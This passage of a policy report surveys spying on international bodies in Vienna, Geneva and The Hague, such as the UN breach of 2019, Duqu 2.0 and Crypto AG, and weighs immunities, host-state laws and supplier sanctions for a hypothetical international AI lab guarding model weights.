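If all these reports are right, the United States, Germany and Iran were spying on the IAEA at about the same time. Germany was then negotiating with Iran alongside Britain and France, so it had reason to want to know what the inspectors thought. An AI inspectorate's leaders would have to assume that several member states could hear their calls about a suspected violation.

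### Computer intrusions in 2012 and 2016

In November 2012 a little-known group calling itself Parastoo published contact details of experts who had worked with the IAEA. The agency confirmed that someone had stolen the data from an old server, which it had already shut down. The group wanted the experts to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities, which suggests a political motive but does not show that a government was behind the theft.

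Contact details are much less sensitive than inspection files, but an intelligence service can use them to decide whom to approach. The GRU, for example, sent fake emails to OPCW employees. The exposure of the contact details also shows the danger of forgotten machines. An AI laboratory that carefully guarded its current model weights could still have an earlier version stolen from an old backup.

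The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including Russia, the United States and Ukraine. In 2016 it was monitoring the fighting in eastern Ukraine, so its internal reports would have interested both sides. That December, it confirmed that it had discovered a major intrusion into its computers several weeks earlier. The French newspaper Le Monde reported that a Western intelligence service blamed APT28, a hacking group that Western governments have linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out such attacks.

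The OSCE acknowledged that the attack had compromised the confidentiality of its network, but the public does not know which files the hackers took. Attributing the attack to the GRU is plausible because it resembles the agency's other operations, but the attribution relies on an unnamed intelligence service. Vienna's organisations have had other intrusions since, including a 2019 breach of United Nations servers in Vienna and Geneva.

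### Russia's diplomats and their equipment

Vienna's international organisations give governments a chance to post intelligence agents there under diplomatic immunity, as The Straits Times' *Austria toughening espionage law to address Vienna’s ‘den of spies’ image* (2026) explains. Russia therefore does not have to smuggle officers into the city as it did in The Hague. It has an embassy to Austria and separate missions to the United Nations and the OSCE, and the Russian diplomats that Austria has expelled in recent years came from all three.

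In May 2026 Austria expelled three Russian embassy employees on suspicion of maintaining spying equipment. Profil reported that satellite dishes on the embassy's roof could intercept communications, according to Meduza's *Austria orders expulsion of four Russian diplomats suspected of spying* (2026). A satellite's signal covers a wide area, so a dish in Vienna can often pick up a transmission meant for a receiver in another country. Spying on the organisations nearby may therefore not be the dishes' main purpose. Strong encryption would keep the contents of a message secret, but the interceptor might still learn who was communicating.

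Austrian police may not enter an embassy without permission, which makes its roof a good place for such equipment. The government can still make the equipment harder to use by expelling the people who maintain it, but only if it also refuses to admit capable replacements.

In August 2026 the Austrian Ministry of Defence warned all members of the armed forces, including the militia, about 21 suspected Russian agents. Vindobona's *Espionage Alert in Vienna* (2026) calls the warning unprecedented and says it caused a political row. The warning does not establish that any of the 21 spied on an international organisation.

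On 23 October Austria ordered four more Russian diplomats to leave, three from the embassy and one from the mission to the OSCE. The foreign ministry said they had engaged in activities incompatible with their diplomatic status, but did not say what they had done or whether they had taken anything from the OSCE. An unnamed Austrian official linked the decision to espionage (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats linked to espionage, official says*). Russia promised to respond but did not say how (The Jerusalem Post, *Four Russian diplomats expelled from Vienna, suspected of spying*).

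The authorities had known about all four for a long time and kept them on internal lists of suspects, according to a Profil report cited by Meduza. An inquiry began only in mid-August, after the news outlet Proekt wrote about links between Russian diplomats in Europe and three Russian intelligence agencies. Leaving a known spy in place saves a security service from having to identify his replacement, but meanwhile the organisation whose employees he is trying to recruit bears the risk.

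Austria has become quicker to expel Russian diplomats. In November 2026 Meinl-Reisinger said that Austria had expelled eight since she took office in March 2025 and had refused entry visas to diplomats in 63 cases. Those refused may not all have been Russian, as ABC News does not give their nationalities. The Straits Times counts 18 Russian diplomats forced out since 2020. If the two counts are comparable, Austria expelled ten in the five years or so before she took office and eight in the following 20 months. Even if all four diplomats expelled in October were on the army's list, 17 other suspects would remain.

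Refusing a visa has an advantage over expulsion because it stops a suspected officer before he can meet anyone or see any documents. Neither measure works against an Austrian citizen or an organisation's own employee who sells its secrets. Prosecution is also difficult, because Austrian law explicitly bans spying against Austria but not against international organisations. A government bill would close this gap. Austria also has to let member states send representatives. If an AI inspectorate opened in Vienna with Russia as a member, Russia would have a legitimate reason to send more diplomats, and Austria would have to work out which of them were spies.

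## What have intelligence services done to international organisations in Geneva?

Geneva hosts the European headquarters of the United Nations (UN), at the Palais des Nations. It also hosts the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners and helps families find relatives lost in wars. Spies have operated in the city despite Switzerland's neutrality, which makes the country an obvious candidate to host an AI body whose members distrust each other.

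### Russian officers at UN meetings

Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (NDB, 2026) rates the threat of espionage in the country as very high. A major reason, it says, is the number of targets, which include international organisations, embassies, companies and universities. It thinks few countries have so many targets so close together. A few states employ dozens of suspected intelligence officers in Switzerland, mostly posing as diplomats, consular officials or technical staff, and other states send officers on short trips.

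Russia has the largest presence, with dozens of suspected officers according to Swissinfo's *Swiss security situation is worsening, says intelligence chief*. Most belong to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, though the GRU, its military intelligence service, also runs agents in the country. The NDB, Switzerland's intelligence service, says much of their work targets other foreigners in Switzerland. In Geneva, Russian officers posing as diplomats attend UN meetings, partly to look for people they might recruit. They can approach these people in a protected place at receptions on Russian premises. The Russian services also recruit online, but the NDB expects them to keep relying on officers in Europe, because an agent who has met his handler in person is more trustworthy than one who never has.

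The NDB ranks China as the second-largest threat. China's stations in embassies and consulates are probably smaller than Russia's, and it relies more on officers who travel under other identities. Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to cooperate with the authorities, including the intelligence services. The authorities could therefore demand help from a Chinese researcher at an international laboratory who has never been a spy.

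The Russian embassy in Bern rejects the allegations of spying, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava (*Svájc lett az orosz hírszerzés egyik európai bázisa*, 2026). The NDB's report names no officers, so outsiders cannot check its count. Boris Bondarev, a Russian diplomat who resigned in protest from Russia's UN mission in Geneva in 2022, gives a similar account of how officers under diplomatic cover cultivate officials and politicians. He now opposes the Russian government, but he has first-hand knowledge of the mission.

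After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many European governments expelled large numbers of Russian diplomats. Switzerland reduced the Russian diplomatic presence much less, as Népszava notes. According to the Federal Intelligence Service's *Switzerland's Security 2023* (2023), the country had one of Europe's highest numbers of Russian intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, partly because it hosts international organisations.

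The Swiss authorities can also refuse to accredit a suspected spy. In 2025 the Federal Intelligence Service (NDB) advised against accrediting 30 diplomats and international officials, though other authorities make the final decision. The host's intelligence service therefore has some influence over who works for international organisations.

The NDB, Switzerland's intelligence service, has limited means of watching suspected foreign intelligence officers who are already in the country. It had 458 employees at the end of 2025, and they also deal with terrorism, violent extremism and weapons proliferation. Phone taps, tracking devices and similar measures need a court's approval, and in 2025 the service used them on only 24 people across all its work. Most of the suspected officers were therefore not under that kind of surveillance, though the NDB may have watched some of them by simpler means.

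### The listening device in the Palais des Nations

In 2004, workmen renovating the Salon Français, a meeting room in the Palais des Nations, found a hidden listening device. UN spokeswoman Marie Heuzé told VOA (2004) that the administration had used the renovation to check the electrical wiring.

The room was a good place to eavesdrop. UN officials used it for video conferences with their headquarters in New York. UN News' *UN Geneva office bugged* reported that the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, met the presidents of France and the Democratic Republic of the Congo there in March 2004. The Irish Times' *UN finds bugging device at Geneva HQ* reported that ministers from major powers had held private talks on Iraq in the same room the year before.

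A UN inquiry could not determine who had planted the device or when, and it is not known which conversations it picked up. A Geneva security expert told VOA that it looked Russian or Eastern European and was about three or four years old. If it was installed when new, it could have picked up both meetings. But the expert had seen only a photograph of it on Swiss television, and an intelligence service can use another country's equipment to mislead investigators.

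Swiss judicial authorities contacted the UN about the device. A Swiss spokesman, Peter Lehmann, said an investigation would require full access to the UN's buildings and staff, according to Swissinfo. Heuzé called the matter "complex" and said the UN would not respond to the Swiss request immediately. The UN's right to keep Swiss police out therefore also made it harder to find whoever had planted the device.

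Installing a microphone inside a wall or a piece of furniture requires access to the room, which a delegate, employee or contractor might have. The UN found this microphone by luck. An AI laboratory would need to search its meeting rooms regularly and watch the people who repaired them.

### Malware in the negotiators' hotels

In June 2015 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, announced that it had found spying software, which it called Duqu 2.0, at hotels that had hosted talks on Iran's nuclear programme. Kaspersky had discovered an infection on its own computers and then checked those of its customers around the world, according to CIO's *The Duqu cyberespionage group compromised venues hosting Iran nuclear negotiations*.

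A spy virus infected three luxury hotels in Europe, while thousands of other hotels were clean. Each of the three was infected before it hosted negotiations between Iran and world powers, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Spy Virus Linked to Israel Targeted Hotels Used for Iran Nuclear Talks*. Nextgov's *Spies Hacked Iran Nuclear Talk Hotels* (2015) lists Switzerland, Germany and Austria as the countries affected. *Cyberattack targeted Iran nuclear talks venues*, a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews, names the Beau-Rivage Palace in Lausanne as one alleged victim.

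Duqu 2.0 used several flaws that the makers of the affected software did not yet know about, so no update existed to fix them. It had more than 100 modules, including one that compressed video, possibly from hotel cameras. According to Global Voices (2015), Kaspersky's researchers thought the hotels' video and audio conference systems might have been targets, but they could not say whether the attackers had gone after individual negotiators. What the attackers recorded is not publicly known.

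Israel is the most likely culprit. It strongly opposed the negotiations, and Nextgov reports that US officials knew Israel had spied on the talks in 2014. The Wall Street Journal cited current and former American officials and outside experts who believed that Duqu was built for Israel's most sensitive intelligence work. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Tzipi Hotovely, denied any involvement. None of the three countries where the hotels were located has publicly named a culprit.

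The following year, the GRU hacked the Wi-Fi at another hotel in Lausanne to steal from anti-doping officials. Diplomats negotiating a limit on AI training would probably also meet in hotels. They could reduce the risk by leaving their usual laptops and phones at home and holding sensitive conversations outside the hotel.

### The UN breach of 2019

In mid-July 2019 hackers entered a server at the UN's office in Vienna through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had released an update that fixed the flaw months earlier, but the UN had not installed it. The hackers probably got in through a system for tracking anti-corruption work at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, according to Sophos' *UN hacked via unpatched SharePoint server*.

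The hackers spread from Vienna to Geneva, where 33 of the 42 affected servers were located. They also compromised the Active Directory, a Microsoft system that stores user accounts and controls what each one can open. An intruder who controls it can pose as almost any employee. The three affected offices (the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna, and its human rights office) had about 4,000 staff in total.

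*Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year* (Aamir, 2020) says the hackers took an estimated 400 gigabytes of data. They reached human resources systems and some administrators' accounts, according to Silicon UK's *United Nations Covered Up Hack*. It is less clear what they got from the human rights office, which may hold testimony from people whose governments would punish them for giving it. A leaked UN document listed the office among the victims, but an official told the Associated Press that nothing there had been compromised.

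The UN's technicians took more than a month to uncover the attack. According to Adams's *Leaked Report Reveals United Nations Suffered Major Data Breach*, they sent an internal alert on 30 August telling colleagues to assume that the attackers had compromised the whole domain. The attackers had deleted the logs that would have recorded their movements. A security specialist quoted in Enterprise Times' *United Nations server hack kept under wraps* (2020) argued that the missing logs alone should have prompted an investigation.

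The UN told its technical teams and the heads of the Geneva and Vienna offices about the breach. It made other employees change their passwords without telling them why. The public found out in January 2020, when the news organisation The New Humanitarian published an investigation based on the leaked document (Help Net Security, *UN hacked*, 2020).

A UN spokesman said the organisation had kept quiet because it could not determine the "exact nature and scope of the incident", according to MobileSyrup's *Leaked report United Nations faced cyberattack* (2020). This is a poor reason for silence, because people who might be in danger need a warning before investigators know everything. Secrecy might have been sensible for a few days or weeks while technicians removed the hackers, but the UN had still said nothing five months after the alert. Aamir points out that it had no legal duty to tell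 anyone.

If an AI inspectorate did not tell the companies it had inspected about a breach, they would remain exposed, because they would not know that they might need to move their chips or replace their passwords.

### The Red Cross intrusion

The ICRC disclosed its breach much faster. It confirmed on 18 January 2022 that hackers had been inside its servers, and announced this the next day in *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). The hackers had reached personal data on more than 515,000 people, including prisoners, missing persons and people separated from their families by war, migration or disaster. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had supplied the data.

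The hackers had broken in on 9 November 2021, so they had been inside for 70 days. The ICRC points out that an average breach takes 212 days to identify, which is a fair defence of its technicians. But 70 days is more than enough time to copy a database, and it would be enough to copy most model weight files unless the laboratory tightly limited how much data could leave its network.

The hackers again got in through a known flaw, this time in software that checks users' identities. The ICRC installs tens of thousands of patches a year, and it admitted to Computer Weekly that it had not applied the patch for this flaw in time. Once inside, the hackers posed as legitimate users or administrators, which gave them access to the data even though it was encrypted. A laboratory that encrypted its model weights would have the same weakness if a single administrator's account could unlock them.

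The ICRC knows the attack was targeted because the hackers had written code to run only on its servers. This suggests a well-funded attacker with a particular interest in the ICRC, which is consistent with an intelligence service but does not prove it was one. Computer Weekly attributed the attack to a "nation-state" in its headline, but the ICRC has not named anyone.

No government has publicly blamed a named state for this intrusion or the one at the UN. A UN spokesman called the 2019 attack "well-resourced" but said the organisation could not identify the attacker. A former hacker for the US government told the Associated Press that it looked like espionage, because the intruders had tried so hard to cover their tracks. State hackers are hard to identify because they route their attacks through rented servers, some of them in Switzerland, and through poorly protected routers in several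 countries, and sometimes leave false clues pointing to another state, as the NDB explains.

Updates were already available for the flaws used against the UN and the ICRC, so the attackers did not need the rare and expensive methods used in Duqu 2.0. An international AI body could prevent many such intrusions by installing updates promptly, but that would not be enough against a state willing to use flaws that nobody else knows about.

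### The cipher machines of Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, whose governments used them to protect messages to their embassies and armed forces. The company took advantage of Switzerland's neutrality, according to Swissinfo, but it secretly belonged to the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Germany's BND. The Swiss government acknowledged in its reply to a parliamentary inquiry that the two services had acquired the company in the 1970s (Bundesrat, 2021).

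The owners had the company export "weak" machines, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with a realistic amount of effort. The machines seemed to work normally, and buyers had no reason to suspect that the CIA could read their messages. If a government sent instructions to its Geneva delegation through one of these machines, the CIA could learn them without a spy in the city.

Media reports exposed the operation in February 2020, and the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services, investigated it. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee's report, found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had obtained reliable information about the company from autumn 1993, and knew that foreign intelligence agencies owned it and that it was exporting weak machines. The service then collected technical details of the encryption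 and lists of customers so that it could break the machines' codes itself.

TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020) reports that the Swiss intelligence service later benefited from cooperating with the foreign agencies, but that the Swiss government learned of the arrangement only much later. According to Swissinfo, committee member Philippe Bauer said the intercepted information had served Switzerland, particularly during a hostage crisis in Libya.

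The evidence in this case is much stronger than in most spying cases. A parliamentary committee of the host state established what the state's intelligence service had known, and the government accepted in its reply that the Americans and Germans had owned the company.

An international AI body should therefore not assume that equipment is safe because its supplier is based in a neutral country. Neutrality is a government policy, and it does not reveal who owns a private company or who has influenced its engineers. The body also could not count on the host's intelligence service to warn it about a compromised supplier. The Dutch services protected the OPCW from the GRU, but the Swiss service had a reason not to warn Crypto AG's customers, because it wanted to read their messages too.

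A buyer cannot rely on a supplier's good reputation with other customers alone, and has to examine the machines it will use itself. Crypto AG never supplied its weak machines to the Swiss authorities, so the company's best-known customer could honestly have recommended it.

The AI body could choose encryption methods that outside experts have studied for years, and let technicians from rival member states inspect the software and take apart machines picked at random. It could also encrypt its most valuable files twice, using equipment from suppliers in two rival countries and a separate key for each. A thief would have to defeat both layers, and the two countries would be unlikely to help each other do it. This would cost more and make the files slower to use, and inspectors could still miss a carefully hidden flaw. Encryption would also not normally protect the model weights while the model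 was running, because the laboratory would have to decrypt them on AI chips, which are far harder to inspect than a cipher machine.

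## What do headquarters agreements and immunities protect, and can the host be trusted?

Under the rule of inviolability, a host's authorities may not enter an international organisation's premises or search its archives without its consent. Swiss police therefore needed consent to enter the Palais des Nations and find out who had planted a microphone there. A multinational AI lab would want the same protection, because otherwise the host's police could get a warrant and copy the model weights. But the rule would also prevent the police from entering the lab to investigate a theft by an employee unless the lab agreed.

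Much of the usual wording comes from the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly of the United Nations (1946) adopted and later organisations copied in large part. An AI body outside the UN would have no such protection until it signed its own agreement with a host.

### An engineer suspected of theft

Suppose a lab's logs show that an engineer copied model weights to a portable drive late one evening. She says it was a backup, but security staff suspect she plans to give the weights to a foreign government.

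The lab's own guards may search a desk because it belongs to the lab, but the police need the lab's consent to enter. Under the IAEA's agreement with Austria, for example, Austrian officials need the director general's consent to enter on duty, and he can set conditions. At the ICC, consent comes from the registrar, who runs the court's administration.

How far this protection reaches depends on how the agreement defines the premises. The OPCW's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, published by Overheid.nl (1997), covers any laboratory or equipment store that the organisation uses for its official functions, even occasionally and regardless of who owns it. Under that definition, a hall that an AI lab rented in a commercial data centre would probably count as premises. A narrower definition might protect the lab's office but not the machines in that hall.

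Emergencies are an exception to the rule that the host needs consent to enter. An agreement in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2016), covers the JIM, a body that investigated who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It lets the authorities presume consent if they reasonably believe that a fire or similar emergency is about to happen and cannot reach the head of the JIM or a designated official in time. This is sensible for a fire, but a dishonest host could use it as a pretext to enter a server room.

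The United Nations convention makes an organisation's property immune from search and confiscation "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The police therefore could not lawfully seize an engineer's lab-owned laptop, even if they found it in her flat. An OPCW immunities agreement in the Hungarian legal database njt.hu has the same rule, which is useful to inspectors who carry laptops abroad.

Her own phone is not the lab's property, and the convention does not protect an ordinary employee's home. With a warrant, the police could therefore search her flat and take the phone, as well as the drive if she had bought it herself. But they might need the lab's consent to open the files and examine the main evidence, the stolen weights. The convention makes all documents that the organisation owns or holds inviolable wherever they are, and the weights would arguably still belong to the lab. That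 wording dates from when documents were on paper, so a new agreement should state whether the protection covers stolen weights.

### Arrest, trial and waiver

The engineer has functional immunity, which protects her from legal process only for official acts. The convention gives explicit immunity from arrest to delegates and visiting experts, but not to ordinary staff. The police could therefore arrest her in the street for a private crime. They could not enter the lab to arrest her, but the lab should not hide her. The JIM had to prevent people from using its premises to avoid arrest.

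Her lawyer would argue that copying weights was part of her job. In 1999, the International Court of Justice considered who decides whether an act was part of someone's job, after companies in Malaysia had sued a UN human rights expert over an interview. It advised that national courts must presume the UN secretary-general's view is correct, and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. If a similar rule applied to the lab, its director could nearly settle the matter by stating that the engineer's work never included taking weights home.

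The director could also waive her immunity. Under the convention, the director has both a right and a duty to do this when immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the organisation's interests. The director judges whether both conditions are met. A director might honestly conclude that a trial would harm the lab, because prosecutors would have to explain in court what she took and how she got past the controls. A less honest director might refuse because the theft was embarrassing.

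Other treaties have different rules for waiving immunity. Under an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's director-general may waive immunity in serious cases of leaked confidential information. Under the ICC's founding treaty, the prosecutor and the registrar each decide for their own staff, while waiving a judge's immunity takes an absolute majority of the judges. At a lab with similar rules, who decides whether to waive an engineer's immunity might depend on the engineer's department.

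Her exact status also matters a great deal. The table below applies the UN convention's rules to an AI lab, with the lab's governing council in place of the UN Security Council.

| Suspect | Can the host arrest the suspect outside the lab? | Who can waive immunity? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the staff | Yes, for acts outside official duties | The director |
| Director | No | The governing council |
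| Deputy director | No | The director |
| Visiting expert on a mission | No, while the mission lasts | The director |
| Member state's delegate | No, during official duties and travel to and from meetings | The member state |

A researcher visiting for three months as an expert on mission would be harder to arrest than a permanent engineer. The lab could avoid this difference by hiring visitors as ordinary staff.

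### If the suspect is a diplomat

If a delegate copied the weights onto a drive during a demonstration for member governments, the host could not arrest him or seize his personal baggage, and his papers would be inviolable. He could send the drive home in a sealed bag. The convention gives these protections to technical experts and secretaries in a delegation as well as ambassadors. The headquarters agreement usually gives diplomats who live in the host state full diplomatic immunity, which also protects their homes.

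Only the delegate's own government could waive his immunity. The convention requires it to do so where immunity would impede justice, but that government decides when this applies, and it may have ordered the theft. The convention does not protect him from his own country's courts, but they are unlikely to punish him for following orders. His immunity for official acts would continue after he left the post.

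The host could expel a delegate who steals the weights, as Austria has expelled Russian diplomats, but the weights would probably be gone by then. The lab has a much better chance of stopping him by controlling access. It can keep delegates out of the rooms where staff can reach the weights, and it can refuse entry to anyone who will not leave his electronic devices outside. The table also shows why member states might prefer to send technical staff as delegates. The lab should require anyone who works on its systems to be its employee, so that the director decides whether to waive that person's immunity.

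### What immunity costs, and why a lab would still want it

Even when the thief has no immunity, the host's investigators need the lab's logs, interviews with colleagues and the engineer's computer, all of which the lab can withhold. The United Nations must cooperate with the authorities to help the administration of justice and prevent abuse of its immunities, but the convention sets no deadline. A delay like the UN's in answering the Swiss over the microphone would give a foreign service time to move the engineer out of the country or destroy her phone.

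The victims of a theft may have no remedy either. A company that had lent the lab a dataset could not normally sue the lab, because the convention gives an organisation immunity from every form of legal process unless the organisation waives that immunity. The convention does require the UN to provide some way of settling private disputes, such as those over contracts. The annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly frees the OPCW from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff.

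The lab also might not have to admit that it had lost anything, just as the UN did not have to in 2019. The UN convention does not require disclosure of a breach, and national laws that require companies to report one are hard to enforce against a body immune from legal process.

Without immunity, a police officer with a warrant could carry off the lab's servers, a judge could order the lab to show its training methods to a competitor that had sued it, and the host's parliament could pass a law requisitioning the weights. The convention forbids all of these as interference by "executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". Other member states would be foolish to pay for a lab that the host could legally take over whenever the model became valuable.

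Immunity also lets an inspectorate reach conclusions the host dislikes. Without it, if the host's companies broke a limit on training, the host's police could search the inspectorate's files to find out what the inspectors knew.

The OPCW's experience is encouraging. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización* (2015), a law journal article, found that the OPCW had protected its immunities adequately, with almost no legal conflicts, although its intrusive inspections raise difficult questions about inspectors' immunities and confidential information. But a lack of legal conflicts is weak evidence against secret theft, and the OPCW holds nothing as easy to sell as model weights. A lab would do best to keep strong immunity for its buildings and files and give its staff much less.

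### Can the host punish the spy?

Once the lab has waived the engineer's immunity, the host needs a law to charge the engineer under. Ordinary offences such as computer crime may apply, but the three main host states in Europe differ on whether spying on an international organisation is itself a crime.

Spying on an international body is not in itself a crime in Austria. The current criminal code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for anyone who sets up, operates or supports a secret intelligence service to the detriment of Austria, and it separately bans military intelligence services working for a foreign power. A spy who took files from the IAEA without harming Austria could fall outside both rules.

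On 11 November 2026 the Austrian government presented a draft that would close the gap. According to trend's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026), a news agency report, spying on EU institutions and international organisations that have their seat in Austria would carry a maximum sentence of five years, and the maximum for spying on Austria itself would rise to ten. The draft would also punish recruiting an agent and agreeing to become one, and raise the penalties for foreign services that damage data or disrupt computers. Because the draft refers to an organisation's seat, it might not cover an AI lab's data centre in Austria if the lab had its headquarters in Paris.

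In mid-November 2026, spying on international organisations was still not an offence of its own, because the draft law to make it one had not yet gone to parliament. A previous justice minister announced a similar plan in 2024, but that government failed to agree on a text before the election, ABC News reports. The present justice ministry produced its draft in April 2026, and the coalition was still negotiating over it in August, according to News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026). The text was public by 13 November and was then due for a review of several weeks before going to parliament for approval.

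The opposition Freedom Party (FPÖ) objects in its press release *Das geplante Spionagegesetz ist ein Anschlag auf die Rede-, Äußerungs- und Pressefreiheit* (2026) that the draft's definition of harm to Austria would include damage to the country's reputation or prosperity. The party quotes the government's explanatory notes, which mention disinformation campaigns and attempts to influence decision-makers, and argues that prosecutors could use the law against journalists and politicians. The release is partisan, and the notes it quotes refer to organised and manipulative campaigns. But an AI lab should still care about the wording, because an engineer who told a newspaper that a model was unsafe might embarrass both the lab and its host, and she should not have to fear a spying charge.

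The Greens, also in opposition, support the change. In *Schutz internationaler Organisationen vor Spionage längst überfällig* (Grüne, 2026), they call the gap a serious security hole that they had proposed closing in the spring. Enforcement may be the greater problem. Anna-Maria Wukovits, vice-president of the prosecutors' association, warned that her colleagues could not handle the extra cases with their current staff, according to *trend*. The historian Thomas Riegler welcomed the draft but did not expect it to reduce spying automatically.

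Dutch law is already stricter. The *Wet van 21 maart 2025 tot wijziging van het Wetboek van Strafrecht* (Staatsblad, 2025) added article 98d to the criminal code, with effect from 15 May 2025. To convict the engineer, prosecutors would have to show that she was secretly involved with a foreign power and deliberately gave it information, an object or data, or did something harmful on its behalf. They would also have to show that she knew this endangered a listed interest. The list includes the security of an international organisation and the "integrity and exclusivity" of high-value technologies, and the theft of model weights would come under either.

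The maximum sentence is eight years, or twelve if the crime takes place in wartime or causes death or serious injury. Anyone who induces another person to commit it faces the same penalty. Dutch courts can also try the crime when someone commits it abroad, so prosecutors could charge the engineer's handler in another country. The maximum prison terms for hacking, bribery and breaches of professional secrecy rise by a third when the offender acts for a foreign power.

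Article 98d can cover information that is not a state secret, and the Government of the Netherlands' *More forms of espionage to be a criminal offence from 15 May* (2025) gives sensitive business information as an example. This suits an AI lab, whose algorithmic secrets would belong to no single state. But article 98d does not cover an engineer who sells the weights to a criminal gang or a private company with no government behind it. Prosecutors would need other laws for that case.

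Switzerland's code is harder to apply. Article 272 of the *Swiss Criminal Code*, as it stood in January 2024, punishes political spying to the detriment of Switzerland or its citizens, inhabitants or organisations. An employee who lived in Geneva could count as an inhabitant, but an international lab would less clearly count as a Swiss organisation. The code's articles on terrorism explicitly mention international organisations, which suggests the legislators could have named them here too.

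Article 273 fits the theft of weights better. It forbids passing a manufacturing or trade secret to a foreign agency, organisation or company, so it would cover buyers that the Dutch article misses. A court would have to decide whether an international body's methods were trade secrets that Swiss law protects. Both articles carry up to three years in prison, and at least one year in serious cases. Article 301, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), also allows up to three years for military spying in Switzerland by one foreign state against another, but does not mention organisations.

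Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code also makes it a crime to carry out a public authority's work in Switzerland for a foreign state without permission. If the lab invited police from another member state to question the engineer in Geneva, those officers could be breaking the law, so the headquarters agreement would have to authorise them.

On paper, the Netherlands offers an AI lab the best protection of the three. A long prison sentence will not deter a diplomat who is immune from trial in the host state, but it may deter local people whose help he needs, such as a technician or a cleaner.

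### The host as a possible thief

The Dutch article covers only people working for a foreign power, so it would not apply to a Dutch agent spying on a lab in The Hague for the Netherlands. The convention would forbid the agent to enter or search the lab, but he might be able to spy without doing either.

A host state controls the ground beneath the building, the streets around it, and the cables and power lines that serve it. Its intelligence service could rent the flat next door or send an officer in with the electricians. It could also appeal to the patriotism of a staff member who is a citizen of the host state and ask her for help. If the lab reported a break-in, the host's own police would come to look for evidence.

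Cables are the easiest of these to exploit at scale. The blog post *On the new Dutch Intelligence and Security Law* (ds9a.nl) quotes a Dutch government announcement that the country would "make optimum use of the data carried on our cables" against Russian and Chinese hackers. The post says the law greatly expands when the Dutch agencies can intercept traffic at internet exchanges, the places where networks connect. Nothing suggests that they have used this power against an international organisation. DutchNews (2026) reported in August that the draft of a further intelligence law would merge the oversight of the two Dutch agencies into a single body. A lab would want to know whether that body could investigate a complaint from an international organisation.

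The United Nations convention bans censorship of the UN's official communications and lets the UN use codes, but it does not mention interception. The inviolability of documents and the ban on interference with property arguably cover interception, but an intelligence service that copies a signal from a cable leaves no physical trace on which to base a complaint. Encryption is a better defence, and the convention requires hosts to allow it.

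There is some evidence that a host state has spied on an international body. In August 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption of internal video conferences at the UN's New York headquarters in 2012. That October a UN spokesman said the United States had given assurances that it was not monitoring the UN's communications and would not do so in future, but these assurances did not cover past monitoring.

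Disputes about the convention go to the International Court of Justice, whose opinion the UN and its members must accept as decisive. This would help a lab in a tax dispute with its host, but it would be of little use against theft, because a case can take years and a judgment cannot undo the copying of a file.

A host has reason not to steal from the international organisations it houses, because it would lose some of them if caught. Austria's foreign minister called espionage a threat to her country's reputation as a seat of such organisations. That concern may be enough to protect ordinary diplomatic secrets, but the weights of the world's best model could be worth far more to a government than its reputation as a host, especially in a crisis. The founders can reasonably trust a host to defend the lab against its enemies, but they should not leave the host able to take the weights by itself.

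### Leverage through suppliers

A state can put pressure on an international organisation without hosting it. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on the International Criminal Court over its investigations of the United States and Israel, neither of which is a member. The first target was the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In June and August the United States added six judges and both deputy prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any assets these people have in the United States and generally forbid Americans and American companies to provide them with services.

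The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft disputed this, saying that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true, because the court could have kept its email service while Khan lost his account. It is unclear from the public record whether Microsoft or the court ultimately disconnected him.

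Because of an order signed in Washington, a senior official at the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his work email, and the Dutch promise to protect the court could not prevent it. For an AI lab, it makes little difference who cut off the access. Judge Nicolas Guillou told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative.

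A lab could change its email provider in a few months, but it could not easily replace its American chips. Large clusters also need spare parts, software updates and engineers who know the equipment. A government that controlled those suppliers could slow the lab down or demand policy changes without stealing anything. It could also sanction individual researchers, who would then have to give up either their work or access to their bank accounts.

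The usual immunities give only partial protection. The UK government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) protects a research organisation's property in Britain from any "freeze" by executive, judicial or legislative action, except to enforce certain final judgments. That would stop the British government from blocking the institute's assets in Britain, but it does not bind an American bank. The UN convention goes further by exempting the organisation from restrictions on importing and exporting goods for official use. If the United States joined the lab and accepted a similar clause, the clause could limit its use of export controls on chips, but a lab founded without the United States would have no such promise.

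The host could also forbid companies on its territory from obeying another country's sanctions, as the European Union does for certain American ones. But a supplier with most of its customers in America might prefer to break the host's law.

### Data embassies

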